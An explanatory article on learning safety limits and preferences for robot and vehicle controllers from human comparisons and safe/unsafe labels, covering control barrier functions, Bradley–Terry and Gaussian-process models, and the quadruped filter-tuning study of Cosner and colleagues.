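# Learning safety preferences for control systems from human comparisons and safe/unsafe labels

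## What does it mean to teach a controller about safety by asking people?

A controller is the rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. In a robot, a car or a medical stimulator, it has to keep the machine out of danger without restricting it so much that it is no longer useful. Engineers often cannot write down the right balance, so some researchers in robotics and machine learning learn it from people's judgments. A person watches the machine, or a simulation of it, and says which of two runs was better or whether a run was safe. A program then fits the controller, or part of it, to these answers.

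### A car that follows another car

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the driver's chosen speed and slows it behind slower traffic. It is a convenient example because three numbers are enough to describe the situation. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses the speed of the car, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Together these numbers are the *state*. The controller, which reinforcement learning researchers call a *policy*, takes in the state and chooses an action, here the force at the wheels. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of states and actions from a run of the controller, and a *segment* is a piece of a trajectory. In one of the paper's simulations, the car started at 18 metres per second, 150 metres behind another doing 10, with a set speed of 22. It held its set speed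 except when the gap required it to slow to the speed of the car in front.

Whether that trajectory was safe depends on a definition. They borrowed a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least "half the speedometer" in kilometres per hour, which comes to 1.8 seconds of travel. With v for the car's speed and D for the gap, the rule is

h = D − 1.8v ≥ 0

At 22 m/s (79 km/h) the car needs 39.6 metres. The states where h is zero or more are only a first attempt at a *safe set*, because Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reserve that term for states from which the system can avoid failure for all future time. A drone flying at a wall too fast to stop is already outside the safe set, even if it has not yet hit the wall.

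A *safety filter* sits between the ordinary controller and the wheels. It checks each command and changes it only when it would take the car out of the safe set, and then as little as possible. This lets engineers design the ordinary controller for speed or economy and leave safety to the filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, divides every filter into a monitor that evaluates commands and a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones.

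One common way to build the monitor is a *control barrier function*. This is a function like h, positive inside the safe set, together with a limit on how fast it may fall: dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number that the engineer picks. Deep inside the set h may drop quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not drop at all, so the car cannot leave. For the following car the limit works out as a ceiling on the acceleration a:

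a ≤ (v_lead − v + αh) / 1.8

Suppose the car is travelling at 22 m/s behind another travelling at 16 m/s, with a gap of 49.6 metres, so that h is 10. With α = 1, the filter caps acceleration at +2.2 m/s², so the car can hold its speed. Lowering α to 0.5 brings the cap down to −0.56 m/s², and the car has to brake. Both settings keep the car in the safe set, but the rides are rather different, and physics doesn't determine which setting to use.

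The guarantee holds only if the car can brake hard enough. If the car in front is standing still, a car at the edge of the set at 22 m/s would have to brake at over 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary brakes can manage. Ames and colleagues therefore built a second, stricter function that accounts for limited braking. The filter also needs accurate values for the machine's mass and the forces on it. In *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) changed the mass and electrical parameters of a simulated Segway by up to 15 per cent without updating the filter, and the filter no longer worked.

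### Why nobody can simply write the rule down

Assuming the worst everywhere can make a robot too cautious to be useful. Hsu and colleagues remark that finding some safe set is easy, since a robot that never moves never collides, but finding one large enough to be useful is hard. Early social robots froze among pedestrians, and prototype self-driving cars took the off-ramp when they could not merge safely onto a moderately busy highway. The problem gets worse when several teams build one machine. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) describes how the assembled system becomes extremely cautious and performs badly when sensing, planning and low-level control each carry their own worst-case margin. Engineers then loosen the margins by hand until the system moves, which gives up part of the theoretical guarantee.

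Another approach is to write a formula that rewards progress and penalises accidents, and let a learning program find the controller with the best score. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked nine published formulas. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine formulas gave the car that crashed the higher score. They then calculated how rarely a car would have to crash for driving to score better than parking. For all nine formulas, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison hardly applies.) These were research prototypes, and a short calculation would have exposed the problem. But all eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed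 their formula had adjusted it by trial and error, watching what the car learned to do.

Some omissions are harder to catch. The simplest safety term in such formulas is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a near miss then scores the same as a drive with room to spare.

Even a formula without mistakes may not suit everyone, because people differ in what they find comfortable. In the US Department of Transportation's *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023), 24 drivers from the Washington area followed a lead car at nine speeds between 25 and 65 mph, with the cruise control at its closest setting. Nearly 80 per cent were comfortable with the gap across the range of speeds, but only 56 per cent were at 45 mph. The sample was small, and the study used only one model of car. Temperament explains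 some of the variation between drivers. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* cites earlier findings that sensation-seeking drivers follow more closely than sensation-avoiding ones. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note that people may also differ in how fast they will let a quadcopter fly near them.

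Comfort and safety are different quantities, however. *Physical safety* concerns what can happen, such as whether the car can stop in time. *Perceived safety* is how safe a person feels. The full report on the driving experiment, the Federal Highway Administration's *Preferred Following Distance as a Function of Speed* (2022), recorded two gaps for each driver at each speed, one that felt comfortable and one that the driver judged minimally safe. Both are perceptions. Perceived safety can also change when physical safety does not. *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort* showed passengers a blue bar on a simulated road and told them that its length was the driver's usual following distance and that the driver had never had an accident. The bar stood for 0.4 seconds of travel, which is under nine metres at 22 m/s. It was meant to create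 the impression that the driver could cope at such a distance. A passenger who believes this will relax, but the car will need just as much road to stop. Anyone who asks people about safety therefore learns how safe they feel, and has to find out separately how well that tracks physical safety.

### Comparisons and labels

A *query* is one question put to a person about behaviour they are shown. In a *pairwise comparison*, the person sees two behaviours and picks the better one. For example, a car might brake early and gently in one run, and get close to the vehicle ahead and brake late in the other. For a *safety label*, the person sees one behaviour and judges whether it was safe. Marks out of ten would carry more information if people could give them reliably, but Knox and colleagues observe that people find it difficult to score trajectories consistently and sometimes find it easy to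 judge one better than another.

The wording of the question matters because people may prefer a run for reasons other than safety. Cosner and colleagues ask for comparisons about performance and labels about safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats the preferred run as the one with less *cost*, a numerical measure of unsafe behaviour. But a passenger who picks the late-braking run may just be in a hurry. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers it realistic to assume that preferences mix several objectives, none of which are given to the learning program beforehand.

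Labels also vary in detail. Labeling a two-minute drive "unsafe" doesn't identify when it became unsafe. Feldman and colleagues have the viewer stop the run at that moment, so each label includes a time and a state. Some viewers will stop it early, when a collision only looks imminent, and the program will learn their caution too.

People are also inconsistent. The same passenger may pick the gentle run today and the brisk one tomorrow, so the program needs a model of how answers come about. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and its later formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It assumes that the person gives every behaviour a hidden score, its *utility* r, and that

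P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/c))

where c measures how noisy the answers are. If A scores one point more than B and c is 0.5, the exponent is −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability is 1/1.135, or 0.88. The person picks A about 88 times in 100. Double the noise to c = 1 and the figure falls to 0.73; with equal scores it is 0.5 whatever the noise. To learn, the program works backwards and looks for the scores that make the answers people actually gave most probable.

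Ten behaviours make 45 pairs, and the model needs only nine numbers to give all 45 probabilities. But it requires preferences to follow a consistent order. If a passenger usually prefers A to B because it is smoother, B to C because it is quicker, and C to A because it leaves a bigger gap, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Fang and colleagues explain this with rock–paper–scissors.

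A controller can have far more than ten behaviours. One with three adjustable settings, each with ten possible values, has a thousand combinations and about half a million pairs. A *Gaussian process* makes it possible to learn about many combinations from a few answers. It is a probabilistic model of an unknown function, here the utility, and gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every combination, including those nobody has tried. The engineer chooses a rule for how strongly the utilities of two combinations are correlated. Cosner and colleagues use a common one, in which the correlation falls off as exp(−d²/2ℓ²) with the distance d between the combinations. If the following gap is the only setting and ℓ is half a second, gaps of 1.8 and 1.9 seconds have a correlation of 0.98, while gaps of 1.8 and 3.0 seconds have a correlation of 0.06. The engineer can therefore learn a lot about a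 1.9-second gap from answers about a 1.8-second gap, but almost nothing about a 3.0-second gap.

### Where "unsafe" begins

Comparisons leave one thing open, however many of them a person answers. Add any constant k to every score:

(r(A) + k) − (r(B) + k) = r(A) − r(B)

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability of any answer, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. Suppose three runs of the car have scores of −1, 0.5 and 2, and a score below zero means "unsafe". Only the first run is unsafe. Adding 3 to every score gives 2, 3.5 and 5, so none of the runs is unsafe. Subtracting 3 instead makes all three unsafe. Any number of comparisons would fit the three lists equally well. Statisticians who rank tennis players can simply set the average score to zero, but an engineer setting a safety limit needs to know the constant.

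A safety label supplies it. Cosner and colleagues model the label as a noisy test of whether the score clears a threshold β:

P(A labelled safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − β)/c′))

with c′ for the noise in the labels. Fix β at zero. Now the constant makes a difference, because adding k to a score changes the probability of the label. Say a viewer calls the first run unsafe and the other two safe, and c′ is 0.5. The original scores give that set of labels a probability of 0.63. The list with 3 added gives it 0.018, and the list with 3 subtracted less than 0.001. Three labels have done what no number of comparisons could. They do have to fall on both sides, though: if the viewer calls everything safe, the program can push all the scores up indefinitely and the fit only improves.

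The two formulas look alike because, as Li and colleagues point out, a safety label is also a comparison, between the run on the screen and an imaginary run exactly on the safety limit.

The scale of the scores is also arbitrary, because multiplying the scores and the noise by the same number does not change the choice probabilities. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) works through this point for a related problem. The arbitrary scale is less of a worry for the boundary, since rescaling does not move zero, and engineers can deal with it by fixing the noise in advance.

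Using one score to explain both comparisons and safety labels requires a stronger assumption, that every safe behaviour ranks above every unsafe one. A passenger late for a train may well prefer a run they would call unsafe, and a single score cannot fit both answers. Using separate scores for the task and for safety avoids this conflict, but it requires asking people about each separately or already knowing one of the scores.

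### What the answers can change

The most modest use of people's answers is to tune an existing safety filter. In the car, this could mean choosing α. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter with an explicit tuning parameter that trades performance against early intervention, and Cosner and colleagues tuned a four-legged robot's filter from comparisons and labels. How much harm a bad answer can do depends on which parameter is being tuned. A poor α makes the ride worse, while a poor choice of the margin that covers sensor error can put the car closer to the one in front than intended.

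People's answers can also shape a controller's driving style within fixed rules. Their answers don't change the 1.8-second limit. They choose only among trajectories that respect it, such as those with a two-second or three-second gap, or with early or late braking. If the rules are right and the controller obeys them, the worst the answers can do is make the ride unpleasant.

People's answers matter far more when they determine the cost itself. The usual tool here is *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which a program finds a controller by trial, collecting a reward and a cost at each step. It looks for the highest expected total reward among controllers whose expected total cost stays at or below a threshold d. For the car, the reward could be distance covered and the cost one point for every second spent closer than 1.8 seconds, with d set at 5. Because the limit applies to the average,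 nine trips without any tailgating and a tenth with fifty seconds of it satisfy the constraint exactly, whereas a barrier function would have ruled out the tenth trip at its first unsafe moment. Li and colleagues treat both the cost and the threshold as unknown and infer them from comparisons and labels. The people who answer then define "unsafe", and if the program learns costs that are too low for the worst runs, a dangerous controller can satisfy the learned constraint.

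The fourth possibility does not change the controller, at least at first. Feldman and colleagues collect the states at which viewers stopped a run and define a *warning region* of similar states. When the machine enters this region, an alarm goes off or a backup controller takes over. The possible mistakes are missed alarms and false alarms, and engineers can count both.

### Why not have people drive?

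Engineers could instead ask an expert to drive the car and infer the limits from what the expert never does. A demonstration provides a whole trajectory, whereas the answer to a comparison or a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information. But demonstrations are hard to interpret. An expert who keeps three seconds behind the car in front may be obeying a limit or may just have time to spare, and as Feldman and colleagues point out, methods of this kind tend to assume a demonstrator who acts optimally for a known purpose. Careful drivers also leave few examples of unsafe driving. Li and colleagues add that collecting detailed demonstrations from experts takes time and money, and that sometimes nobody can provide them.

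In an *intervention*, the person takes over while the machine is running and steers it back to safety or nudges it in the right direction. This captures both the moment of danger and a remedy, but it requires someone who can handle the machine at short notice, while stopping a video requires only someone who is paying attention. The categories overlap somewhat (*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* mentions work that infers constraints from people's preferences between demonstrations), but easier questions generally provide less information per answer. Finding the best of a thousand combinations of settings takes at least ten yes-or-no answers even if every answer is reliable, and people's answers are not.

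## How can people's answers tune a controller that already has a safety filter?

Cosner and colleagues tuned the safety filter on a four-legged robot by having a person compare runs and label them safe or unsafe. The filter had four adjustable settings, and the grid of values they considered held 13,310 combinations. They settled on one after 120 runs. Their work, presented at a conference on learning and control in June 2022, was the first to tune a barrier-function controller from preferences.

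The robot, a Unitree A1, had to walk to a goal past several obstacles. It was not given their positions in advance and had to estimate them from its cameras.

### The filter and its four settings

The filter ignores the legs and treats the robot as a point with a heading. It issues two commands, a forward speed and a turning rate, written together as v, and a separate walking controller moves the legs to match. The ordinary controller proposes v_nom, the command that would take the robot to the goal if nothing were in the way. For each obstacle, the filter computes

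h = d − r − ζ cos(ψ − θ)

where d is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, r is the sum of their radii, ψ is the robot's heading and θ is the direction of the obstacle. The constant ζ makes h smaller when the robot faces the obstacle than when it walks past. Twenty times a second, the filter solves this problem:

choose v to minimise ‖v − v_nom‖²

subject to G·v − φ‖G‖² − a − b‖v‖ ≥ −αh for every obstacle

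G holds two numbers, the change in h per unit of forward speed and per unit of turning, so G·v is dh/dt for a robot that does exactly what the filter commands. Without the three terms in the middle, the inequality would be the condition for the following car, dh/dt ≥ −αh. Each of those terms adds a margin for error.

The effect is easiest to see when the robot walks straight at an obstacle. Every metre forward takes a metre off h, and a slight turn makes no difference at first, so G is (−1, 0) and the inequality becomes a speed limit:

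forward speed ≤ (αh − φ − a) / (1 + b)

The robot has to stop when h has fallen to (φ + a)/α.

**α** sets how late the filter intervenes, as it did for the car. The filter in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* works in discrete time and uses an equivalent parameter, s. With s = 1, the filter only checks that the next state is still safe. With s = 0.1, h can fall by at most a tenth of its current value per step.

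**φ** allows for the legs not following commands exactly. If the actual motion differs from the command by at most δ, the difference reduces dh/dt by at most ‖G‖δ. The filter includes a margin of φ‖G‖² to offset this. The shortfall, ‖G‖δ − φ‖G‖², is largest when ‖G‖ = δ/(2φ), where it equals δ²/(4φ). So h can drop below zero, but no lower than −δ²/(4αφ). With α = 3, φ = 0.6 and δ = 0.2, that is about 6 millimetres below zero. Lowering φ to 0.1 makes it 33 millimetres. Control theorists call this property *input-to-state safety*, meaning that the violation stays small as long as the disturbance does.

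The settings **a** and **b** account for camera errors. If the estimated position of an obstacle is wrong, h and G are wrong too. Setting a subtracts a fixed amount, and b subtracts an amount that grows with the command, because an error in G matters more when the robot moves faster. A barrier function with these two terms is called *measurement-robust*.

The simulated robot stayed safe but never reached its goal when every margin was set for the worst case. Cosner and colleagues wanted a less cautious controller, and they let the person watching choose how cautious it should be.

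### How the program chooses the next runs

The learning program, Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, modifies LineCoSpar, which Tucker, Cheng and colleagues developed in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) to tune how an exoskeleton walks. The new program models the combinations' utilities with a Gaussian process. Before anyone answers a question, each combination has an estimated utility of zero and the same large uncertainty.

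The first three combinations are random. After the runs, the person compares them for performance and labels them for safety. The program uses the two sigmoid formulas from the previous section, with preset noise levels and β at zero, to calculate how probable each answer is for given utilities, and multiplies these probabilities together. It then looks for the list of utilities r that minimises

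S(r) = −ln P(answers | r) + ½ rᵀΣ⁻¹r

Here Σ is the table of covariances between combinations. The first term is large when the utilities make the person's answers improbable. The second is large when the utilities are far from zero or differ sharply between neighbouring combinations. The utilities at the minimum are the best estimate, but the program also needs a measure of their uncertainty, and their exact distribution has no convenient formula. The *Laplace approximation* replaces that distribution with a Gaussian with its peak in the same place and the same curvature there.

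For example, suppose the estimate for a single combination starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the label noise is 0.5. One "safe" label moves the estimate to about 0.52 and reduces the standard deviation to about 0.75. The estimate is now on the safe side of the threshold, but the uncertainty is still larger than the estimate.

Doing this for the whole grid would take a covariance table with 177 million entries. LineCoSpar instead draws a new random line through the four-dimensional grid each round, always passing through the best combination tried so far. It considers only the combinations nearest the line and those already tried. With 30 combinations near the line and 90 already tried, the table has 14,400 entries.

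The safety-aware part is a test that Cosner and colleagues borrowed from ROIAL, another exoskeleton algorithm. A combination stays in the running only if

mean + λ × standard deviation > β

They set λ to −0.5. With β at zero, the estimated utility must be more than half a standard deviation above the threshold, so the combination must have at least a 69 per cent probability of being safe. This allows a risk of up to 31 per cent on each run. But it rules out any combination about which nothing is known, because a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 give a score of −0.5. The program can therefore only move outwards from combinations that people have judged favourably. In the example above, the single "safe" label lets the program try that combination and others within about two-thirds of the correlation length ℓ.

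The program makes the final choice by *Thompson sampling*. It draws one possible set of utilities at random from the Gaussian and picks the combination with the highest utility. It does this three times to get three runs. Suppose that one combination has an estimate of 1.0 ± 0.2 and another 0.6 ± 0.8, and that the two are independent. The second has the higher utility in about 31 per cent of draws, so the program mostly tries the combination that already looks good but sometimes tries the one that might turn out better. A third combination at 0.3 ± 1.0 would also be picked occasionally, but the program excludes it because it failed the safety test.

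Cosner and colleagues compared the program with ordinary LineCoSpar in 50 simulated searches. The safety test reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the program still located the best combination almost as accurately as LineCoSpar did. A more negative λ reduced unsafe runs further. However, conditions were ideal for the program because the simulated person's utilities came from the same Gaussian process it used to model them.

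### Simulation, laboratory, grass

Learning started in simulation, with 30 rounds of three runs each. Cosner and colleagues shifted every obstacle's measured position sideways by 10 centimetres to imitate a camera error. They then continued on the real robot, indoors for seven rounds, until the user was satisfied, and outdoors on grass for three more. In total, they tried at most 0.9 per cent of the grid.

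| | α | φ | a | b | Stops head-on at h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range searched | 0.5–5 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–0.05 | |
| Worst-case setting | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0651 | 0.485 | 0.28 |
| Preferred after simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| Preferred after indoor runs | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Preferred after outdoor runs | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The last column follows from the speed limit above. Each stage on the real robot let it come closer to an obstacle before stopping. On grass the change came almost entirely from φ, the margin for imprecise legs, which fell from 0.6 to 0.1. Wanting a smaller margin on rough ground would be odd, and nine runs are too few to tell whether the user did.

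With the preferred settings, the robot walked between the obstacles and reached its goal at every stage. Cosner and colleagues show on video that the outdoor setting also worked with other arrangements of obstacles. In simulation, they report only minor safety violations during learning. They plot the lowest values of h but do not say how many runs the user labelled unsafe. A violation means that h went below zero. This is not necessarily a collision, because a robot facing an obstacle at h = 0 still has a clearance of ζ.

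The paper refers to the person who answered the questions as "the user" throughout and reports no panel of participants, so we can't tell whether a second person would have arrived at similar settings. Cosner and colleagues say on their conference poster that the method requires no domain expertise. That may be true of answering the questions, but someone still had to design h, choose the range of each setting and fix the noise levels. For safety, the ranges turned out to matter more than the answers.

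### What is left of the guarantee

A theorem guarantees that the filter keeps h at or above −δ²/(4αφ), provided that the estimated position of an obstacle is never wrong by more than ε and that a and b are large enough. The minimum for b is ε times the most that G can change per metre of error. The minimum for a is ε times the most that αh can change per metre, plus ε times the most that φ‖G‖² can change per metre.

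The worst-case setting in the table is Cosner and colleagues' estimate of the minimums for α = 2 and φ = 0.5. The paper may have printed the figures for a and b in the wrong order. An error of 10 centimetres can change h by 0.1 and αh by 0.2, so a would have to be at least 0.2, but the paper gives 0.0651. Swapping the two figures also moves the stopping point from 0.28 to 0.49, which better fits a robot that was too cautious to reach its goal.

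In either order, the minimum for b is above 0.065, but the largest value in the grid was 0.05. This minimum doesn't depend on α or φ, so none of the 13,310 combinations in the grid satisfied the theorem for errors of the size Cosner and colleagues had assumed, and its guarantee didn't apply no matter how the user answered.

A large a could in principle make up for a small b, and b‖v‖ is small anyway because Cosner and colleagues capped the forward speed at 0.3 metres per second and the turning rate at 0.4 radians per second, which keeps ‖v‖ at or below 0.5. But the settings learned on the real robot leave no spare margin for a 10-centimetre measurement error. Outdoors, with α at 5, that error changes αh by 0.5, and a was only 0.4. Indoors, with α at 4, it uses up the whole of a, and b was zero. The outdoor robot stops head-on when it measures h as 0.10. If the obstacle is 10 centimetres closer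 than the cameras indicate, the robot stops exactly on the boundary, and any overshoot by the legs takes it across.

None of this shows that the robot was unsafe. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, and worst-case estimates of this kind usually leave a large safety margin. Cosner and colleagues describe their method as relaxing the worst-case bounds in favour of what works in experiments. But this replaces a proof with 120 runs and one person's impression of them, which is much weaker evidence about rare failures. The filter still helps because it gives the robot a sensible basic behaviour, which is to slow down near obstacles, and more so when moving fast. People's answers can make that behaviour bolder or more timid but cannot easily turn it into something else.

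### When a bad setting is merely undesirable

Algorithms for *safe exploration* try never to test a setting that might fall below the safety threshold. Cosner and colleagues considered this too restrictive. They saw an unsafe setting of the filter as undesirable but not necessarily catastrophic, since any positive values of α, φ, a and b give the robot some protection against disturbances and measurement errors.

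This is a rather weak general argument, because some protection may not be enough. The stated condition also did not always hold, since the grid included zero for φ, a and b, and the preferred indoor setting had b = 0.

The conditions of the experiment are a better justification. The robot walked among stationary obstacles at no more than 0.3 metres per second, or about 1 kilometre per hour. Before the hardware runs, 90 simulated runs had already steered the search away from the worst settings. A collision under these conditions means a delay of a few minutes and perhaps a scratch. The same test with λ = −0.5, which accepts a 31 per cent chance that a run is unsafe, would be indefensible for a car on a public road or a machine strapped to a patient.

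Robots that touch people need a different approach even at low speed. *PrioriTouch* (2025) describes a robot arm that touches people along its whole length and learns which contacts they mind most. Testing a new order of priorities among these contacts on the person could suddenly raise the force elsewhere on the body. So when the person complains, the arm retracts to a safe position while the program tests new orders in a simulation of the situation, and the arm resumes only once the program has settled on one.

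### Asking about safety and quality separately

Safety-Aware LineCoSpar fits one utility to both kinds of answer. Shortly before, Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021), in *C-GLISp*, had kept them apart. Their program asks three things about each new run: whether it was feasible, whether it was satisfactory, and whether it was better than, worse than or as good as the best run so far. "Infeasible" covers anything unacceptable, such as an unstable vehicle. The program fits a separate function to each kind of answer and then tests the settings with the lowest value of

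estimated cost − bonus for unexplored settings + δ_G × P(infeasible) + δ_S × P(unsatisfactory)

In the driving example below, δ_G starts at 1 and δ_S at 0.5. The program scales the estimated cost so that the gap between the best and worst settings tried so far is 1. A 40 per cent chance of being infeasible therefore adds 0.4, and the program may still choose the setting if it is promising or unexplored. Cosner and colleagues exclude suspect settings, whereas Zhu and colleagues only penalize them, and reduce δ_G when the program has been predicting the feasibility labels badly. This keeps poor predictions from steering the program away from good settings, but on a real machine it means less caution when its predictions of danger are least reliable.

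On the hardest of three mathematical test problems, 96 of 100 searches ended with a feasible setting, compared with 66 for an earlier version of the program that received only comparisons and 33 for a standard alternative. But among the searches that ended feasibly, the typical result was further from the optimum than with the earlier version, because the program used more of its runs to locate the feasible region. Zhu and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile when infeasible runs are costly or dangerous, which seems right.

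They then tuned a simulated car that keeps its lane at 50 kilometres per hour and overtakes a slower vehicle. The car used *model predictive control*, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead under constraints, carries out the first step and plans again. They tuned five settings, including how often to plan and how far ahead. Zhu, the first author, answered all the questions. She labelled a run infeasible if the car hit the other vehicle, if it swerved about, or if the computer took longer to make a plan than the interval between plans. After 50 runs and 49 comparisons, the car overtook smoothly. With the chosen settings it planned every 85 milliseconds, and the slowest plan took 79. A slightly slower computer would have made these settings infeasible by Zhu's own rule, and a person watching the car drive well would have no reason to suspect it, so planning time is better checked with a timer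 than by a person.

*Preferential Bayesian optimisation* is closer to the method of Cosner and colleagues. It uses comparisons between points to find the best point of a function that nobody can measure directly. González, Dai and colleagues introduced it under that name in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017). Coutinho, Castillo and Reis, in *Human-in-the-loop controller tuning using Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, applied it to a simulated industrial controller with two settings. An outside expert wanted a fast, stable response with little overshoot. After 40 comparisons, the expert saw the method's final result next to those of two other methods, and chose it in three of five trials. With about half as many runs and only 15 comparisons, he chose it in all five. The difference is probably luck, since more data should not make a method worse. Eight choices out of ten is still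 well above the three or so expected from guessing.

Their expert could not label a response unacceptable. This hardly matters in simulation, but on hardware the program may keep returning to settings that cause damage.

### Reporting a crash

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) lets the person report crashes as well as compare runs. The program then treats every successful run as better than every crashed run, so twelve successes and three crashes produce 36 extra comparisons without another question. These comparisons lower the estimated utility of settings near the crashes, and the program tends to search elsewhere. The method needs no threshold fixed in advance and no separate model of safety. In tests on artificial problems where about half of all settings crashed, it reduced the share of runs that ended in a crash from 30 to 11 per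 cent and found slightly better final settings.

They then tested the method on three machines. In one trial, three members of the laboratory each spent 15 runs teaching a small quadcopter to do a backflip, and their answers tuned two timing settings. One person ended up with a small flip, another with a round one and the third with a fast one. Each had two or three crashes. A run with a crash took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for a run without one, so avoiding crashes also saved time.

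The second machine was a motorised pendulum that had to swing upright. It failed in 4 of 20 runs with the crash button, 8 of 20 without it and 9 of 20 with random settings. With a small weight attached, the failures were 6, 8 and 12. The ranking was the same both times, but with one person and 20 runs per method, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Menn and colleagues do not guarantee safety, and they deliberately define a crash loosely, as any behaviour the person does not want and the machine can recover from. On the third machine, a self-balancing one-wheeled robot, three of the "crashes" reported on a ramp were runs in which the robot turned too slowly. Such reports are useful if the aim is to please the driver, but anyone who later used them as safety labels would be treating slow turning as dangerous.

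In *How to Capture Human Preference* (2025), an expert used only comparisons to set up a real robot arm to push a block to a target, and was satisfied with the result. Unlike in some other recent hardware trials, the expert was not asked about failures.

The closest recent relative of Cosner and colleagues' work, in that it also tunes a barrier function, drops comparisons altogether. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, consider an operator who flies a drone with a control stick that can push back. A safety filter calculates what the drone ought to do, and the stick pushes with a force proportional to the difference between that and the operator's command. How early and how hard it pushes depends on two gains, k₁ and k₂, in the condition

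d²h/dt² ≥ −k₁h − k₂ dh/dt

When a machine's commands set its acceleration, the gains in the filter's barrier condition determine how early and how strongly the filter pushes the machine away from obstacles. An operator might want a strong early push near pedestrians and a gentle one near a wall, but even an expert finds it hard to work out which gains produce this. Instead, the operator watches a recording of the flight and corrects the force at a few moments. A Gaussian process fills in the moments between, and the program adjusts the gains until the filter's forces match the corrected ones as closely as possible. Different kinds of obstacle can have their own gains. Each correction shows how much too weak or too strong the push was, so it provides much more information than a comparison, which provides a single bit.

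In Zhang and Tron's design, the drone always follows the operator rather than the filter. However well or badly the gains are learned, they cannot override the operator, who can push through the resistance and even fly into the wall.

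## Can a controller learn a person's style without learning to break safety rules?

Cosner and colleagues let the user's answers reduce the safety margins. A stricter design fixes the safety rules first and uses people's answers only to choose among behaviours that satisfy all of them. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) built such a method for self-driving cars. They use the rolling stop as an example of why it is needed. Drivers sometimes prefer to creep past a stop sign without fully stopping, and a program that learned only from their preferences could learn to do the same.

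### Rules that come with a score

Karagulle and colleagues write the rules in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Examples of such rules are "always keep at least 2 metres from the pedestrian" and "eventually come to a stop".

The notation also gives each run a number, its *robustness*, which measures how comfortably the run kept a rule or how badly it broke it. For the 2-metre rule, robustness is the smallest value of d − 2 during the run, where d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres. A car whose closest approach was 5 metres scores 3, and one whose closest approach was 1.5 metres scores −0.5. For "eventually", the score is the largest value during the run, because the condition only has to hold at one moment. Two rules joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores, and two joined by "or" get the higher. In every case,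 a positive score means that the run kept the rule, and a negative score means that it broke it.

*Weighted signal temporal logic* multiplies the scores by positive numbers before comparing them. Suppose the car must also stay below 10 metres per second near the crossing. Then

score = min(w₁ × distance margin, w₂ × speed margin)

and the program learns w₁ and w₂ from comparisons. Here are three runs under two sets of weights:

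| Run | Closest approach | Top speed | Margins | Score, w = (1, 1) | Score, w = (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 m | 9 m/s | 3 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3.5 m | 6 m/s | 1.5 and 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 1.5 m | 4 m/s | −0.5 and 6 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

B ranks first when the weights are equal, but halving the weight on distance puts A first. Lowering a weight makes its rule matter more among safe runs because the smaller product sets the score. A passenger who picks A over B therefore rules out all weights in which w₁ is more than two-thirds of w₂.

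Run C comes last both times, and no choice of weights can change that, because a positive weight times −0.5 is always negative. Shrinking w₁ moves C's score towards zero, but A and B stay above zero. The same is true of long formulas with many nested rules, since a minimum or maximum only selects one of the existing numbers and multiplying by a positive weight never changes a sign. If a passenger prefers C to A, the program can't reproduce that answer. It looks for the weights that reproduce as many answers as possible and gets this one wrong.

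The rule for stop signs needs a small change. The robustness of "speed equals zero" is minus the speed, which is zero at best, so all proper stops would tie at zero whatever the weights. Karagulle and colleagues replace this part of the rule with a term that is plus infinity if the car stopped and minus infinity if it didn't, so that the other margins rank the proper stops.

### Tests with people

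Karagulle and colleagues tried the method on two simulated scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, they generated 100 trajectories that followed the rules and made 50 pairs from them. Eight people aged 25 to 35 chose the trajectory they preferred from each pair. The program then drew 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best. It learned from 35 of a person's answers and predicted the other 15. The researchers repeated this with ten random splits.

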